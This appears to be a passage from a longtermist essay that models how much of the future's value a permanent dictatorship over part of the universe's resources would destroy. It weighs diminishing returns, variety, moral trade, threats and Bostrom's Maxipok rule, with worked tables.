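On the other hand, neighbours can restrain a regime by showing its rulers and people that something better is possible. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978 and saw how far China had fallen behind, and China began its market reforms that year.

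Another country's success does not always persuade rulers to reform. South Koreans are now more than 20 times wealthier than North Koreans, and South Korea grew rapidly even while it was under authoritarian rule. Few examples could be clearer, but North Korea's rulers have responded by blocking outside information and stopping their people from leaving.

Foreign pressure has a similarly mixed record. In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki accords, which included a commitment to respect human rights. Dissidents such as the Charter 77 group in Czechoslovakia then demanded that their governments keep it. The Czechoslovak government jailed some Charter 77 signatories, but the accords gave dissidents a public standard to appeal to and an audience abroad.

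Being able to leave helps people directly, and can also hurt regimes that mistreat them. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, some of whom later helped its enemies. But when leaving is easy, a regime may close the border. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after about three million people had left.

AGI could weaken these restraints. A regime that no longer needed human workers would lose nothing when they emigrated, so it would have less reason to keep them, whether by treating them well or by stopping them from leaving. Subjects of an indifferent regime might therefore find it easier to leave than East Germans did. The people most likely to remain trapped would be those whose rulers wanted to convert or punish them. Designed subjects might not want to leave, even for a richer, freer neighbour.

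We can't tell from history whether rivals provoke more repression than they prevent, because every regime so far has had rivals. Their effect probably depends on the ruler's motives. If a ruler represses people out of fear, removing foreign threats should help his subjects. A sadist or fanatic might behave worse without those threats, especially if only the risk of intervention had restrained him.

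A treaty that guaranteed every regime's borders could therefore reassure some rulers while leaving others free to do as they like at home. Althaus and his co-authors warn that any system of broad sovereignty risks giving fanatics unchecked power within their own territory. They suggest that the most important rule in a future constitution for space might be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being.

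Other powers could make their guarantee conditional on that ban and on a right to leave, with inspections to check compliance. A ruler who mainly wanted wealth and safety could accept those terms without giving up much. A fanatic who believed punishing the wicked was a sacred duty would probably refuse, and the other powers would then have to decide whether to use force.

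## How the expected loss depends on the share

Whether other powers should pay a high price to remove or restrain a small permanent dictatorship depends on how much of the future's value it would destroy. The simplest model divides all usable resources between an authoritarian regime, which holds a share s, and free societies, which hold the rest. Let F be the value free societies create per unit of resources and A the value per unit under the regime, with unused resources counting as zero. The total value is then

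V = (1 − s)F + sA

If free societies held everything, the total would be F, so the loss is

F − V = s(F − A)

Suppose the regime holds 20% of resources. If nothing of value exists under its rule, A is zero and the world loses 20% of F. If each unit of its resources produces as much suffering as a unit held by free people produces good, A equals −F and the loss is 40% of F. Half of that loss is the good that free people would have created with the regime's resources, and half is the suffering that the regime adds.

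When A is negative, a large enough regime cancels all the good elsewhere. This happens at the break-even share, F/(F − A).

| Value under the regime (A) | Loss from a 20% share | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as free societies (0.5F) | 10% | None |
| Zero | 20% | 100% |
| −F | 40% | 50% |
| −10F | 220% | About 9% |
| −99F | 2,000% | 1% |

A loss of more than 100% means that the universe as a whole is worse than an empty one.

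F may be far below the best that people could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, while the top 0.1% of futures score at least 0.48. If free societies achieved only the average, and a cruel regime made its territory as bad as those top futures are good, A would be about −15F. A regime with about 6% of resources would then cancel out all the value that free societies created with the rest.

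A low F also makes it easier for a dictatorship to do better than free societies. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a society under a permanent world dictator could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. If A were higher than F, lock-in would raise total value, at least for someone who doesn't value freedom for its own sake.

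The model also assumes that free people would otherwise have used the regime's resources, and that the regime doesn't affect anyone else's. If another dictator would have taken the same territory, removing this one might gain nothing. And if free societies had to spend 5% of their resources guarding against a regime with a 20% share, the world would lose another 4% of F.

### When value is not proportional to resources

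The model gives the billionth flourishing galaxy the same value as the first. Many people would disagree. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose. It says that giving up a guarantee of this future for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction seems wrong, however good the future that the gamble might bring. If this is right, value has diminishing returns, and humanity could lose most of the universe and still have a future close to the best.

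How much protection this gives depends on how one combines good and bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two kinds of view: some subtract the bad from the good and then apply diminishing returns to the result, while others apply diminishing returns to the good and the bad separately. The next table compares these for a regime with 20% of resources. For illustration, it assumes that using a share x of all resources well achieves x/(x + 0.01) of the highest possible value, so using 1% well achieves half of it.

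| How value adds up | Loss if A = 0 | Loss if the regime creates as much bad as free people would have created good |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 20% | 40% |
| Diminishing returns to good minus bad | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Diminishing returns to good and bad separately | 0.2% | 96% |
| Diminishing returns to good only | 0.2% | About 2,000% |

Any form of diminishing returns makes the loss trivial if the regime merely wastes its territory, but the loss can be almost total if the regime fills that territory with suffering. In the third row, free societies already have nearly all the good there could be, so their extra territory adds little to offset the suffering the regime causes. In the last row, suffering has no such limit, and the suffering in the regime's fifth of the universe outweighs everything else many times over.

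Suppose one star system's worth of good is enough to get more than halfway to the highest possible value, and one system's worth of bad gets equally far towards the worst. If good and bad count separately, a single terrible system among the roughly 10²² within reach would keep the future below half the value of the best possible future.

The second row is the only one in which a fairly large and cruel regime does little damage, but it has an odd implication. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future with a million galaxies of good exactly balanced by a million of bad, which in this row is no better than extinction. Adding one star system of common-sense utopia would make that future mostly great. They also argue that diminishing returns may hardly matter if they apply to the value of the whole universe. If alien civilisations are numerous, everything humans do is a small addition to a vast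 total, and small additions count almost in proportion to their size.

The best uses of resources may also produce more than a thousand times as much value per unit as most other likely uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this possibility but remains agnostic about it. If it is true, the loss depends mainly on which resources the regime takes. Taking a fifth of the universe from people who would have wasted it would destroy very little value, while taking only 1% could destroy most of the future's value if that 1% belonged to the few people who would have used it best.

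### The worth of variety

If variety matters, the loss may also not be proportional to the share. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill argues that a world of many different excellent lives is better than one that repeats a single excellent life, even a slightly happier one. He compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. Each good experience brightens its own spot and the area just around it. The first few experiences of a kind add noticeable light, but near-copies add less and less.

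Suppose there are a thousand kinds of good life, each equally valuable once enough people live it. A world government that allowed only one kind would lose 99.9% of the possible value, even if all its subjects were very happy. A regime that controlled 20% of resources and imposed the same rule might lose almost none of it, because free people could still live all thousand kinds with the other 80%. If variety matters in this way, global lock-in is worse than it would be if we only added up happiness, but partial lock-in is usually less bad.

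One exception would be the regime destroying a culture that existed only inside its borders and that nobody could recreate, because that kind of life would then be gone everywhere. Also, the discount for near-copies may apply only to enormous populations. MacAskill suggests that value could rise almost in proportion to the number of very similar experiences until there are a great many of them, so the subjects of one country on Earth might count nearly in full.

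It is less clear whether repetition should make suffering matter less. If it does, a regime that inflicted the same torture on billions of identical minds would add little harm after the first large group. MacAskill admits that some of his view's implications for very bad worlds are "hard to stomach". One alternative he lists is to apply the view only to good experiences and let suffering add up in full. A small cruel regime would then still be a very serious harm, however varied the free world was.

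### Bargains between powers

Powers that share a universe can also bargain, which could change A, F and the share itself. In *Convergence and Compromise* for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that groups with different values could gain enormously from trade, because each can give up what it values less. They compare this to a rich collector buying nearly every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait, despite having only a small fraction of the world's wealth.

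Some groups might care much more about our solar system than about distant galaxies. A nationalist regime of this kind could give up its claims on the galaxies in return for guaranteed borders on Earth. It would still rule just as many of the people alive today, but its share of the universe's resources would fall almost to zero.

Other bargains could improve life under the regime. If its rulers were indifferent to the digital minds that worked for them, outsiders who cared about those minds could pay the regime to treat them better. Suppose the regime has a 20% share and A is −F, so that total value is 0.6F. Free societies give it a further 5% of all resources, and in return it makes all its territory half as good as theirs. The total rises to 0.875F, so the loss falls from 40% to 12.5% even though the regime's share has grown to 25%.

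Bargains work less well if both sides want as much territory as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who agree that worship is all-important but disagree about which god to worship. Each would gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper. A ruler who wanted endless temples or shrines to himself would likewise have little territory to spare.

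Wealth might not make such a ruler generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their $16 trillion, but give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that income.

Rulers who want people to suffer are even harder to pay off, because outsiders would be asking them to give up what they value. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that "pure conquerors", unlike fanatics, would in principle be open to moral trade and compromise. A payment might still persuade a fanatic to punish fewer people, but only if he wanted something else more.

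### Threats between powers

The same differences in values make extortion possible. Suppose a regime holds 20% of resources and creates nothing of value, so the total is 0.8F. It threatens to use a twentieth of its territory to create suffering worth −50F per unit, or −0.5F in total, unless free societies give it another 10% of all resources, which it would also waste. If they give in, the total falls to 0.7F. If they refuse and the regime carries out the threat, it falls to 0.3F. Giving in looks better if the threat is made only once, but it gives the regime a reason to make another.

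Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on many moral views, carrying out threats with even a small fraction of resources could destroy most of the future's value, either because bad outcomes weigh more than good ones or because they take fewer resources to create. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources, because they may be less willing to threaten others and so could only lose resources through threats, not gain them. If nobody could use such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would probably lead to a mostly great future, except on views where value is directly proportional to resources.

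Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in much depth and that little public writing on them exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They are also unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. The technology that makes bargains trustworthy could make the problem worse, because a regime that could build AI systems certain to keep a promise could presumably also build ones certain to carry out a threat.

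A single world ruler has no equals to trade with or extort. Nobody else has resources to offer in exchange for better treatment of the ruler's subjects, so the subjects' lives depend entirely on what the ruler wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect trade to achieve less when only a few people have power, because those few are less likely to include anyone with the right values.

When control is partial, a ruler and his rivals can bargain with or threaten each other, so the loss could be much smaller or much larger than s(F − A). A selfish ruler could even have a reason to be cruel, because he could demand concessions from humane rivals in return for stopping.

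### Whether losing a fifth is an existential catastrophe

Ord leaves the threshold for an existential catastrophe vague, but he writes that in one "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which quotes this passage, recommends adding "the vast majority" to his definition. It classes smaller permanent losses as "non-existential trajectory changes" but stresses that they can still be important. By this standard, a regime that wastes a fifth of humanity's potential does not cause an existential catastrophe.

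A fifth of resources can be much more than a fifth of value, however. Applying the thresholds of 50% and 90% that Greaves suggests to the simple model gives the share that a regime would need to hold for certain:

| Value under the regime (A) | Share that loses 50% of value | Share that loses 90% of value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 90% |
| −F | 25% | 45% |
| −10F | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| −99F | 0.5% | 0.9% |

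A regime with exactly a fifth of resources passes the 50% threshold if A is below −1.5F, and the 90% threshold if A is below −3.5F. So partial lock-in can be an existential catastrophe, but only if the regime is large or its subjects' lives are terrible.

The label "existential catastrophe" would matter little if people compared expected losses. It matters more because of Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it strictly would make no effort to prevent a permanent dictatorship over a fifth of the universe if that did not count as an existential catastrophe.

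*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the Maxipok rule with an example about authoritarian control. In the example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through greater control over its citizens and a loss of diversity. Following Maxipok would mean creating the government, even though the expected value would be 95% with it and 99% without it.

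The essay divides the benefit of any action into two parts:

Benefit = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. Suppose there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if humanity avoids it, a 5% chance that a regime wastes a fifth of the future. K₀ is then 99% of F. Removing the risk of partial lock-in would be worth 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9% of F. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth 0.99% of F. Someone following maxipok would ignore the first gain, although it is almost as large as the second.

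A rule that ignored partial losses would do little harm if they were rare. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarising the essay, suggested that most kinds of lock-in that move humanity away from the best futures leave less than 10% of those futures' value, and so would be existential catastrophes anyway. But the reader accepted that an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one would be an exception, and partial lock-in is a division of this kind.

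Another reader argued that if resources were divided among vast numbers of groups, the total would be close to the average and hard for anyone to change. That is plausible if no group is extremely good or bad. But a regime whose territory had a value of −10,000F per unit would need only 0.01% of resources to cancel everything good.

### Achieving the best and preventing the worst

The model helps explain why Althaus thinks lasting partial control matters much more to people focused on s-risks than to people focused on achieving the best future. People who mainly want a great future care about all of F − A, including the good that never comes to exist, while those who mainly want to prevent suffering care about A only when it is negative and give little or no weight to the good in the rest of the universe.

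Suppose there is a 0.3% chance that a regime takes over everything and creates nothing good or bad, and a 1% chance that a cruel regime keeps 1% of resources, and that A equals −F.

| Outcome | Expected loss of value | Expected suffering, measured in units of F |
|---|---|---|
| Empty global lock-in | 0.3% | 0 |
| Cruel lock-in over 1% of resources | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The global case is fifteen times as important as the partial case to someone who wants the best future, but only the partial case matters to someone who cares only about suffering.

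If both regimes were equally cruel, they would have the same relative importance from both perspectives in this model, because suffering and lost value would both rise in proportion to the share. The perspectives would still differ on other risks. A 1% risk of painless extinction has an expected loss of 1% of F, fifty times that of the cruel regime in the table, but it creates no suffering. People who want the best future therefore have to weigh partial lock-in against extinction, while people focused on suffering may see partial lock-in as one of the main dangers.

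Many people hold views between these positions. If someone thought suffering mattered a hundred times as much as an equal amount of good, they would in effect treat A as −100F. A 1% chance of the cruel regime keeping 1% of resources would then be an expected loss of about 1% of F, roughly the same as a 1% risk of extinction.

Giving suffering this much more weight has uncomfortable implications. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a view on which common-sense utopia is nearly as good as anything could be, while bad outcomes get worse without limit. The worst feasible future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Anyone who held this view and gave that worst future more than a one in 10²² chance would have to regard humanity's survival as bad in expectation. Greaves notes that people who don't regard extinction as enormously bad need some other benchmark for existential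 catastrophe.

One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future would contain many lives not worth living, because people could choose to end such lives. The reader made an exception for suffering created as a threat. This argument is less reassuring for life under a permanent dictatorship, because a regime that wanted to punish people could stop them from dying.

### Combining probability and severity

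The expected loss is the probability of lock-in multiplied by s(F − A). The first probability in the next table, 0.3%, comes from Clare's current calculation for global lock-in, which replaced his earlier figure of about 1 in 30,000. The other probabilities are illustrative. The losses are percentages of F, calculated as if each share were exact and each regime permanent.

| Case | Probability | Share | A = 0 | A = −F | A = −10F |
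|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.3% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| A fifth, less likely | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| A fifth, more likely | 5% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| A hundredth | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.55% |

The ranking is the same in each column because every regime is equally harmful per unit of resources. Compared with a 0.3% chance of losing all resources, a 1% chance of losing a fifth of them is slightly less serious, and a 5% chance of losing a fifth is more than three times as serious.

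The ranking can change if the regimes differ in how much value their territory has. If a global ruler's territory has no value, the expected loss from global rule is 0.3%. A 1% chance of a regime with a fifth of resources gives a larger expected loss if A for that regime is below −0.5F. Even the regime with a hundredth of resources gives a larger expected loss than global rule if its A is −10F.

Nobody knows A in advance, so an estimate should average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A is 0.5F (half as good as free societies) and a 10% chance that it is −10F. The average is then −0.55F. With a 20% share, the expected loss is 31% of F, and about 70% of that loss comes from the −10F case. An estimate based only on the most likely value of A would put the loss at 10% of F.

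Adding the expected losses for different shares can count the same outcome twice. The chance of a regime holding "at least 20%" includes the chance of it holding everything. If the chance of it holding at least 20% is 5%, and global lock-in accounts for 0.3 percentage points of that, the chance of a partial case is 4.7%. With A at zero and every partial regime holding exactly 20%, the combined expected loss is 0.94% plus 0.3%, or 1.24%. Adding the first and third rows of the previous table would give 1.3%.

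The error grows with the number of thresholds. The next table divides the middle exceedance curve from the earlier estimates into separate bands. It assumes the shares of population and value-producing resources are equal, and that A is zero. The typical shares are illustrative.

| Largest permanent regime's share | Probability | Typical share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to under 10% | 2.8% | 3% | 0.08% |
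| 10% to under 50% | 2.4% | 20% | 0.48% |
| 50% to under 100% | 0.3% | 70% | 0.21% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 0.30% |
| Total | 5.8% | | 1.07% |

Using the chance of reaching each threshold, instead of the chance of ending in each band, would give about 1.5% and overstate the expected loss by roughly 40%. Counting only global lock-in would give 0.3% and leave out more than two-thirds of the expected loss.

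The bands also cover only the largest regime. If one dictatorship permanently held 20% of resources and another held 10%, the world would lose the value of both shares, so the true expected loss could be higher than 1.07%. A regime that held a fifth of the world for centuries and then conquered the rest belongs only in the last band, because its long-term share is 100%.
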